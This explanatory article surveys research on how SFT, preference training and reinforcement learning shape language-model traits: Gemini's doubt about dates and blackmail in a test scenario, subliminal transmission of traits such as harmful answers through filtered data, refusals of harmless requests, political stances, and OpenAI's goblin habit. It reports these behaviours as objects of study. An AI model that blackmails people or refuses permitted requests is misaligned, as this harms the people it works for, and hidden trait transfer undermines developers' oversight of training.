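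To choose among these explanations, Engels and Nanda compared Gemini's pipeline with that of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The two pipelines had different base models, prompts and example answers. Gemini 3 Flash showed the traits after its own SFT and Olmo did not, so the researchers could swap one of these at a time and see when a trait disappeared.

Training the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with the answers from that data, produced a model without the tendencies to doubt the date and to blackmail. Pretraining had therefore not fixed either trait permanently. Training the same base model on the same prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro brought both traits back. Only the answers differed between the two runs, so they had to be the main cause.

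| Training data for the base model of Gemini 3 Flash | Doubt about the date | Blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Olmo prompts, answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Olmo prompts and answers | Largely gone | Largely gone | Lower |

A model may blackmail less often because it doesn't notice that it could. This was probably true of Olmo, which almost never recognised the opportunity in its reasoning. When the researchers trained Gemini's base model on Olmo's answers, it recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but when it did, it blackmailed less often than any of them. Training on Olmo's answers therefore changed how the model responded to the opportunity as well as how often it recognised it.

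The team repeated the experiment with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, two Chinese models. Teachers that showed more of a trait tended to produce students that showed more of it, but the students' rates differed from their teachers'. Students doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often than their teachers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and after that it made little difference which model had written the answers. Something specific to Gemini's prompts seems to elicit it. Perhaps they don't specify an emotional tone, or some of them lead the teacher to write frustrated answers, which then become training examples. Engels and Nanda did not investigate why. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data.

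Changing the SFT answers was enough to remove most of the behaviour for two of the traits, but for negative emotion the base model mattered too. The same post-training can therefore produce different habits in different base models, as also happened with refusals in Beam. When Reflection increased the size of an early version of Beam from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training data and recipe the same, the rate at which the model refused harmless requests fell by nearly half. The rate at which it handled harmful requests correctly also fell, by 3.1%.

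### Why replacing answers works and deleting them does not

The team next looked for which answers mattered, first by mixing Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Doubt about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail rose faster, so a fairly small share was enough.

The researchers then split the prompts by content. Prompts that mention dates were the important ones for doubt about the date, and prompts that involve roleplay were the important ones for blackmail. Each group made up about 5 to 10% of the data, or 500 to 1,000 prompts. The corresponding trait appeared when the model trained on Gemini's answers to one of these groups and Olmo's answers to all the other prompts, but not when the sources were swapped. But when the researchers deleted the group and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the trait remained almost as strong as before.

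The SFT loss helps explain why. It is a sum over the answers in the training set, so a deleted answer contributes nothing. Training no longer teaches the model to question dates in such documents, but it doesn't teach the model to accept them either. The model generalises from the remaining 9,000 or so answers, all written by Gemini. Replacing the answer does train the model to accept the date. If Olmo's answer summarises a document from 2026 without questioning the date, a model that would have questioned it has a high loss on that example, and training lowers that loss.

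The same point holds if post-training is seen as a choice among characters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Gemini's answers to ordinary questions give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a character who distrusts surprising dates over one who trusts them. Deleting the date-related answers leaves those odds in place, so the distrustful character still has 80% of the weight. Now suppose this character would be 100 times less likely than the trusting one to write Olmo's date-related answers. Adding those answers changes the odds to 4 to 100, which reduces the distrustful character's weight to about 4%.

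Engels and Nanda don't know if this explanation is right. They think the model may instead generalise from milder versions of the behaviour in the remaining data. For dates, these would have to be quite indirect, since the filter removed every prompt that mentioned a date, even when Gemini's answer showed no doubt. Engels and Nanda suspect that doubting the date fits well with the rest of Gemini's manner, so the model can reconstruct the habit without seeing examples of it.

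Their more specific explanation for blackmail is that Gemini has a strong tendency to play along with roles, and the test gives it a role in a melodrama. Passing on the tendency to roleplay therefore also passes on the blackmail. Much of the blackmail score may reflect a willingness to follow the plot. This also helps explain why the trait spread so easily. Almost every swap affected blackmail, including one with prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset within Olmo's data. Using Gemini's answers to the WildGuardMix prompts that either model refused was enough to increase blackmail, though these made up less than 1% of the mixture. Only the swap on date mentions affected doubt about the date more than its share of the data would predict.

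It is therefore safer for developers to replace a bad answer with a better one than to delete it. SFT data can cause a habit even when a search of that data finds no examples of it.

### How this differs from subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can survive filtering. They gave a model a system prompt telling it to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They removed any sequence that didn't fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though it had been fine-tuned only on numbers.

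The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and with code and mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. It could also pass on a tendency to give harmful answers. The team read many of the examples and ran AI classifiers on them, but neither method reliably detected the trait.

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Among pairs of different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

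Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and a simplified case shows the idea. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its love of owls. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step changes its weights by

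step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = η · |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This is true whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, J would describe a different model and the argument would not hold.

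The Gemini traits don't fit this account well. Google DeepMind notes that the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different weights. The replacement experiment is further evidence against it. If hidden patterns in all of Gemini's writing carried the trait, the 90 to 95% of answers that Gemini still wrote should have transmitted most of it. But using Olmo's answers for the prompts that mentioned dates was enough to remove the doubt. The subject of the examples therefore mattered, unlike in the owl experiment.

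Both experiments show that a new model can learn a trait from an older one through data that nobody would object to. This complicates the conclusion that SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, gave Gemini its traits. The teacher that wrote the SFT answers had its own post-training, which may have included reinforcement learning that caused the trait. Goblins also got into OpenAI's SFT data. Engels and Nanda suggest using this kind of transfer deliberately, since a good behaviour should be easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has learned it, for instance through reinforcement learning.

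### Reflection's equation for how a trait grows

Reflection trained two versions of Beam from the same checkpoint, one for coding, reasoning and other agent work, and one for helpfulness, honesty and safety. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The company then used both as teachers for a single student model, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models for V4.

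While developing the second teacher, the team tried to predict from the SFT checkpoint how each behaviour would change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites other companies' findings that most safety-relevant behaviour is present after SFT, and supports the view that the checkpoint is predictive. But the team's predictions were better when they combined a behaviour's frequency in the checkpoint with how strongly the reward favoured it. The team took the mathematics from population genetics, which models the spread of a gene similarly.

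Beam's training used a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

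Let p be the share of answers that have some trait, such as an unnecessary bulleted list. Suppose that answers with the trait score g standard deviations higher, on average, than answers without it. The group's average lies between the two, and closer to whichever kind is more common, so the average advantages are

with the trait: (1 − p) · g

without the trait: −p · g

If 10% of the answers have the trait and g is 1, the answers with the trait have an average advantage of 0.9, and the others have an average advantage of −0.1.

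Each batch of training changes the log-weight of a behaviour, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a shared constant. The change equals a learning constant c, times the share of answers that show the behaviour, times their average advantage. A behaviour's share matters because the model can only learn from answers that it actually writes. The two changes are

with the trait: c · p · (1 − p) · g

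without the trait: c · (1 − p) · (−p · g)

The trait's log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)), are the difference between the two log-weights. Subtracting the second change from the first gives Reflection's growth equation:

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · p(1 − p)

Here t is training time. The trait becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. If g is close to zero, the trait stays about as common as it was after SFT.

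The factor p(1 − p), which also appeared in the calculation by Shapira and colleagues, makes rare traits slow to change. It is 0.25 for a trait found in half the answers and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for a trait found in 1%. With the same g, the log-odds of the rarer trait therefore grow about 25 times more slowly. The difference is even larger in percentage points, where the speed is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), because a given change in log-odds moves the frequency less when a trait is rare.

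| Current frequency | p(1 − p) | Growth in log-odds, relative to 50% | Growth in percentage points, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |

If g stays constant, a trait that rises from 1% to 50% will spend 88% of that time below 10%. For most of the run, reinforcement learning would seem not to have affected the trait.

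In practice g may not stay constant, because it depends on how much the rewards vary within a group. If only the trait affected the reward, g would be 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at a frequency of 1% and 2 at 50%. The rare trait's log-odds would then grow only about 5 times more slowly than those of a trait at 50%. The factor of 25 applies when other qualities, such as accuracy, cause most of the variation in rewards.

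In the exponential formula for RLHF, the same gap in reward multiplies the odds of a rare trait and a common one by the same factor. Reflection's growth equation instead describes how fast a trait changes during a run, and it has no penalty to stop the change. A trait with a positive g would eventually take over completely, but a real run may end long before that.

It also implies that if two competing behaviours have the same positive average advantage but one is ten times as common, the common one gains log-weight ten times as fast and its lead grows. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates similar "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a simplified setting, focusing on the model's state just before reinforcement learning.

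### How well the equation worked

Reflection can measure p and g before training starts, from a few dozen groups of scored answers. It estimated the learning constant from one completed run and reused that value for the others. The team first tested a version of the equation for the reward itself, in which the reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler prediction, based only on the best answer the model could find in several tries, correlated at 0.46.

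This is good evidence that a model's state before reinforcement learning helps predict the result. It is less direct evidence about individual traits, because a part of the reward, such as instruction following, combines many behaviours. On traits, the report says the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. The team used such forecasts to change the reward and suppress answers that relied too much on templates and unnecessary formatting. The report doesn't say how common these habits were before and after.

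It does give figures for some other behaviours, such as declining to answer factual questions when the model doesn't know the answer. The early model rarely did this, leaving reinforcement learning almost nothing to amplify, so the team added examples to the SFT data, two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third correct answers. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer then earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

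Before reinforcement learning, many of the model's abstentions disappeared when it reasoned for longer. Of the test questions on which it abstained at a low reasoning setting, it answered 41% incorrectly at a high setting. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 12%. SFT had introduced the habit of abstaining, and reinforcement learning made it more reliable.

During reinforcement learning, the second teacher's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, and its rate of complying with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. When Reflection merged the two teachers into the final model, the refusal rate fell by 4.4% and the compliance rate rose by 9.9%. If each percentage is relative to the previous stage, the final model refused harmful requests only about 3.5% more often than the SFT model and complied with harmless ones about 1.6% less often. Comparing only those two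 models would miss the larger changes in between.

Reflection started a new student with its own SFT instead of continuing to train the second teacher. The reversal may therefore mean that the student did not learn all of the teacher's caution, rather than that the merged model unlearned anything.

Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. As a side effect, the model began to ask needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. These became less common after Reflection added two penalties, one for unnecessary content and one for asking when it should have answered. The growth equation doesn't predict that a behaviour will spread from one kind of task to another, because it considers only whether the reward favours or disfavours a trait in the training tasks themselves.

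The report also describes a case in which the usual test scores at the SFT checkpoint didn't show how a change to the SFT data would affect later learning. The team rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversations to make it shorter and less formulaic. Right after SFT, the model scored no differently against rivals. But with the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on the rewritten examples improved much faster.

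Reflection's g measures how much the reward favours a trait, but not whether the judge rewards the trait itself or something that tends to come with it. A developer would need to change the judge in the first case, but might do better to change the tasks in the second. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They want such measurements to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

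### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind found that certain traits were about equally common before and after the later stages of Gemini's training. Reflection's equation predicts this for any trait with a g near zero. Reinforcement learning that mostly rewards correct mathematics and working code may give almost the same reward whether or not the model doubts the date in a document. The equation also predicts little change for traits that are very rare or nearly universal, and for any trait when the training run is short.

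On this reading, the finding would still stand even if the commenter who blamed Google's post-training team was right about the cause. If the team rewarded safe behaviour too weakly or on the wrong tasks, g would be small, and Gemini would keep the habits it had after SFT. The same may not hold for a company whose rewards favour or punish those habits more strongly.

The two teams disagree about what to expect from a new model. Google DeepMind's result might lead a developer to check how common a trait is after SFT and assume that reinforcement learning won't change this much. Reflection's experience suggests checking the reward as well, because a trait can become much more or less common if the reward favors or penalizes it. Reflection's view is better supported, since its prediction held up across many runs, while Google DeepMind compared two models from one family. But Reflection's evidence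 also comes from one family, and its strongest result is about rewards rather than traits.

Google could test the explanation with little compute, because it has the SFT-only versions of Gemini and the rewards it used to train the production versions. It could have the SFT-only models write a few dozen groups of answers, score them with those rewards, and calculate g for cheating, refusals and the other traits. If g is near zero for all of them, the two findings are consistent. If the rewards strongly favour or punish a trait that is neither very rare nor nearly universal, and its frequency didn't change, then Reflection's equation leaves out something important about Gemini.

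Neither result would fully explain where Gemini's doubts about the date came from. The swapping experiment traced them to answers like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also doubts the date. To find out why 3.1 Pro does this, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on its training, and then perhaps on the training of the model that wrote its examples.

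## How each training stage moves stances on political questions

Bhatia and colleagues asked small open models 550 questions, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", at many points during post-training. SFT on one public dataset made a Llama model much more neutral on immigration, while SFT on another made the same base model more supportive. The people who built the datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration.

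### One base model and two datasets

The team fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One dataset was WildChat, from which they used about 256,000 examples of real users talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other was Alpaca, with about 47,000 tasks and answers that an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 examples written by people.

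The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. The team chose 50 questions on each of eleven topics, including abortion, the death penalty and climate change. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o gave the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The stance is toward the topic, so answering "no" to a question about closing the gates to immigrants counts as support for immigration. The average probability of a stance over a topic is roughly the share of answers that took that stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements, with 92% agreement.

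SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points. The datasets differ in the same way. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive.

The shift towards neutrality came very early, with the neutral share close to its peak after about 540 of 6,000 updates (9% of training). The team saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 updates, so the model may have changed even sooner.

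Fine-tuning can also change political answers in ways one wouldn't expect from the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, which might also follow from the theory that training selects a character. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear political lean.

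### Where the neutral answers came from

The neutral responses in WildChat are mostly refusals. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral conversations and found that GPT-3.5 avoided the question in 62% of them and gave a balanced answer in 38%.

A model fine-tuned on these conversations learns to avoid political questions as a side effect, because the SFT loss covers every token of the example answers. The model learns what the developer wanted, such as clear explanations, along with whatever else the answers contain, such as GPT-3.5's reluctance to discuss immigration. Its refusal to answer a political question is therefore weak evidence on its own that the developer has a policy of neutrality, although the developer may have one and may even have published it.

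Training on Alpaca moved the student in the opposite direction, even though an OpenAI model wrote those answers too, which makes it even harder to infer a company's policy from a model's stance. But Alpaca and WildChat also contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the answers. The team could test this by having another model answer WildChat's prompts and training on those answers instead, as Engels and Nanda did with Olmo's prompts.

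### Stances that base models already have

Bhatia and colleagues left the study of pretraining to later work. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model often took sides, though not always the same side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version gave a neutral description of Medicare for All and began to list arguments for and against abortion access.

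Tam had previously found a direction in the post-trained model's internal representations that separates tweets by Democratic and Republican members of Congress. Strengthening the model's activity along that direction could make its output more partisan. Across the 84 sentences, the post-trained model's scores on this direction covered less than a quarter of the range of the base model's scores. Tam concludes that post-training stops partisanship from reaching the output but does not remove it. The difference between the two models' answers is clear without the comparison of ranges, which is weaker evidence because Tam found the direction using only the post-trained model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan.

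*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political stances in training data. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, the team's classifier found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.28 in the SFT data and 4.46 in the DPO data, although political documents made up only 2.6% of the SFT data, compared with 6% of the pretraining data. The team also had Olmo 3 and two other models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated at 0.88 with those in their training data, and this was already true of most of the base models.

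The correlation across eight issues is evidence against the idea that a model's political views begin with SFT. But it can't establish which dataset caused a stance, especially since the pretraining datasets of all three models leaned in similar directions.

The two results are compatible if pretraining largely determines which side a model takes when it has to choose and SFT determines how often it takes a side. Ceron and colleagues measured agreement and disagreement, whereas Bhatia's models could answer at length and avoid the question. Asking the same checkpoints both kinds of question would test this.

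### Why ordinary preference data changes stances less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on about 61,000 preference pairs from each of two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer's average exceeds the other's by a set margin.

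The paper calls the resulting changes in stance "minimal", but its figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in supportive answers, then the change in neutral ones.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5 | +7, −13 | +11, −10 |
| Immigration | +11, −10 | +2, −12 | +18, −17 |
| Action on climate change | +20, −18 | +1, −10 | +27, −24 |

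A 27-point rise in support for climate action is not "minimal", though PPO's effect on abortion stances is. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 18 points, more than the 15 points from SFT on Alpaca that the paper presents as a real effect. The share of neutral responses also fell in all nine cases. UltraFeedback's ratings partly measure helpfulness, so refusals may often have been the lower-rated answers, though the team didn't test this.

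These shifts are still smaller than WildChat's 38 points, partly because the two answers in most preference pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Suppose both answers support immigration and the rater prefers the shorter one. DPO then makes the short answer more likely relative to the long one, and a reward model learns to give short answers higher scores. Neither is likely to change the assistant's support for immigration much. In Reflection's growth equation, g would be close to zero for the stance.

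To test this explanation, the team had a larger Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One set of runs treated the supporting answers as preferred, and the other the opposing answers. DPO now had a large effect on the Llama model that had gone through SFT on WildChat. Support for immigration rose by 53 points when supporting answers were preferred, and opposition rose by 46 points when opposing answers were. On abortion, the figures were 84 and 90. PPO and SimPO had much less effect, and neither raised the preferred stance on immigration by more than 15 points.

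The team attributes this difference to the algorithms, for example to the KL penalty that keeps PPO close to the SFT model. But the team also set learning rates, which scale the size of each update, according to published advice, and the rate for DPO was 20 times as high as the other two. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithms.

PPO also had a large effect in some runs. In models trained with SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points when training favored the opposing answers, compared with 26 for DPO. (The paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen on every topic in these runs, probably because of a copying error, so the result may apply to only one of them.) PPO may have had a large effect only in some runs because it learns from answers the model writes itself. A model that usually refuses to discuss immigration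 will rarely write an answer opposing it, so the reward model has few such answers to score highly.

### Training on two groups' opinions

The Llama and Qwen experiments show which way a dataset pushes a model, but not whether the model ends up more one-sided than the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the mixture of opinions exactly. They took Pew Research Center survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave opposing answers. They also compared two levels of education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They reworded half of the questions 25 times each and trained on those versions, using eleven mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% Democratic answers in steps of 10%.

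The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 2 7B. Each went through SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the chosen mixture, and any earlier stages used equal numbers of answers from the two groups.

The team scored a model by its agreement with Democrats:

agreement = D / (D + R)

D is the number of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the Democratic majority, and R is the number on which it matches the Republican majority. If p is the Democratic share of the training answers, then

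amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

After SFT on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, an amplification of 0.12 over the share in the data. With 40% Democratic answers, the score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 in the Republican direction.

The next table gives the amplification in percentage points, averaged over the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 25. The last column is the mean over all three models and all three pairs of groups.

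| Training | Llama, party | Qwen, party | Olmo, party | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 12.9 |

The exponential formula that DPO shares with RLHF predicts DPO's strong effect. Suppose the Democratic answer wins in 15 of a question's 25 versions, giving it odds of 1.5. With β = 0.1, the value Liu's team used, training to the optimum multiplies the model's starting odds of giving that answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began at 50% would give the Democratic answer 98% of the time.

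The result for SFT is more surprising, because the SFT loss is lowest when a model copies the proportions in its data. The scoring probably explains part of this, because it counts only the most probable answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability counts as agreeing with Democrats on that question every time. If the team assigned the answers to the reworded versions at random, a 60% mixture would give about 85% of the questions a Democratic majority, and a model that copied the data perfectly would get an agreement score of about 0.85. When Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring with the models' full probabilities, amplification persisted overall but fell most for SFT. Users would still see the amplification in any app that always picks the most probable token.

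GRPO amplified less, perhaps because it learns from differences among the eight answers the model writes to each prompt. After DPO, the model gives one answer such a high probability that all eight will often be the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

On questions the training had not covered, the models' answers moved towards the majority view in the training data but did not generally become more lopsided than that data. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering.

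### Which later training can undo a stance

Liu's team also took eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and tried to bring them back to 0.5. A second round of SFT could do this for all eleven, using mixtures with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. With DPO, an evenly balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach 0.5.

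Using both DPO and GRPO was generally less effective. When GRPO came last, no mixture could restore balance in 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 Qwen models and 8 Olmo models. This order had also produced the least amplification, so its low amplification may be partly because the last stage did little to change the model, rather than because it represented the two groups more faithfully.

An earlier stance can also persist after later training changes a model's answers. Some of the Llama models favoured Republican answers after SFT and Democratic answers after one more stage. Halving the change in weights from that last stage flipped 59% of these models' Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 1% for models that had favoured Democrats throughout. Testing only the finished models' opinions would not have revealed this difference.

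### Passing a stance to another model

Stances can spread to new models through data with no political content. Researchers chose pairs of Llama teacher models that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the answers.

The students leaned slightly in their teachers' directions. On the survey questions covered by the teachers' training, the two teachers in a pair differed by an average of 63 points in agreement, and their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. The direction was the same for all three students on all three tests. Two of the students were Qwen and Olmo models, so the theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, doesn't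 explain the effect.

The students may have picked up a habit of choosing certain option numbers. On the common-sense test, where the options were "1" and "2", some teachers chose "1" 13% of the time and others 95%. But the students also leaned the same way as their teachers when trained only on written solutions to math problems, so this habit can't be the whole explanation.

Option numbers are a more serious problem for the main experiment. When the team reversed the order of the survey answers, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, so training on more Democratic answers led to less agreement with Democrats. The models had largely learned to pick particular option numbers rather than opinions.

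### From small models to deployed assistants

Both studies found that SFT moves a model's stances towards those in its data, much as Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and SFT. Their DPO results also agree, although they seem to conflict. DPO had a modest effect on stances when Bhatia's team used ordinary pairs of answers, but a large effect when the two answers took opposite sides, as they always did in Liu's experiment. In both studies, the effect of a later stage depended on what the model had learned before it.

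It is less clear how far the numbers apply to a deployed assistant. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters or went through more than three stages of post-training. A commercial assistant is usually much larger, has had many more kinds of training, and may have a system prompt or written rules that call for neutrality. Many assistants also reason before they answer, which removed most of the amplification in Liu's experiment.

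The format of the questions also matters. Tam points out that many studies reporting a left-wing lean in language models use tests such as the Political Compass, which ask whether the model agrees with a statement. A model that would normally list arguments on both sides has to pick one, so its answers may lean left even if its ordinary conversation does not. Liu's multiple-choice questions also leave no room for a balanced answer, so they can't measure the main change that Bhatia's team saw after SFT on WildChat.

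Open questions can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a preference. An assistant that gives a balanced answer about immigration may still favour one side when a user asks for a single word or asks it to choose between two policies. A fair test of a deployed assistant would therefore ask both open and closed questions about the same issue, and change the order of the options.

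## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality spread goblins to the rest

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for one of the assistant's optional personalities. OpenAI could see the data and rewards behind the habit, which outsiders can't do when they test a commercial assistant's political stances.

### The first counts

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%.

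Most faults in a model show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training statistic, which developers can then link to a particular change. The goblins caused neither, and a single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless. OpenAI did not find the first rise in goblin mentions especially alarming. It noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time it looked at which users were getting answers that mentioned goblins.

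Many of them had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI gave Nerdy its own system prompt, instructing the model to be a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI has published don't mention goblins or any other creature.

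OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This is weak evidence against an origin in pretraining, and the evidence from training is stronger. A base model trained on a lot of fantasy forums might associate goblins with nerdy people, so the Nerdy prompt would lead it to mention goblins more often than other prompts would. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

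### The reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from training its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. Comparing rollouts from different tasks could have been misleading, because a request for a fantasy story calls for goblins and might also tend to get high scores.

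The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it scored rollouts with creature words higher than those without. A reward unaffected by the words would have done so in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. Even with only 21, tossing a coin for each dataset would put 16 or more in favour only about once in 75 tries.

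The reward therefore fairly clearly favoured answers with goblins in them. In Reflection's growth equation, g was positive in most of the datasets, though OpenAI doesn't report its size.

The audit doesn't show whether the word "goblin" itself earned the higher score. The reward was supposed to favour playful answers, and those may contain more creatures. OpenAI could check by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little bug in your code" and scoring the answer again. A lower score would show that the reward favoured the word rather than the jokes around it. If the reward favoured the jokes, training might lead the model to overuse another word once it stopped saying "goblin".

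In either case, OpenAI intended the playful style, and the goblins were a side effect of training for it. OpenAI described the style in a system prompt and built a reward to encourage it, so a user who chose the Nerdy personality and got a joke about entropy was getting what OpenAI intended. Nobody at the company decided that the model should talk about goblins, and OpenAI says it "unknowingly" gave high rewards to creature metaphors.

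The audit also doesn't explain where the first mentions of goblins came from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, so the model must have mentioned goblins before the reward encouraged it. One reader of OpenAI's account suggested that the source was an influential blogger who had called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but dropped the idea after learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before the blog post. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. There may be no special source. People sometimes use goblins as metaphors, so a base model will too, and an occasional goblin would have been enough for the reward to reinforce.

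### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. To find out whether the Nerdy training was responsible, the company tracked how often the two words appeared during training in responses with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

A simple model shows what this means. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose training raises the score of "goblin" by an amount b, whatever the prompt. For a rare word,

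new probability ≈ old probability · exp(b)

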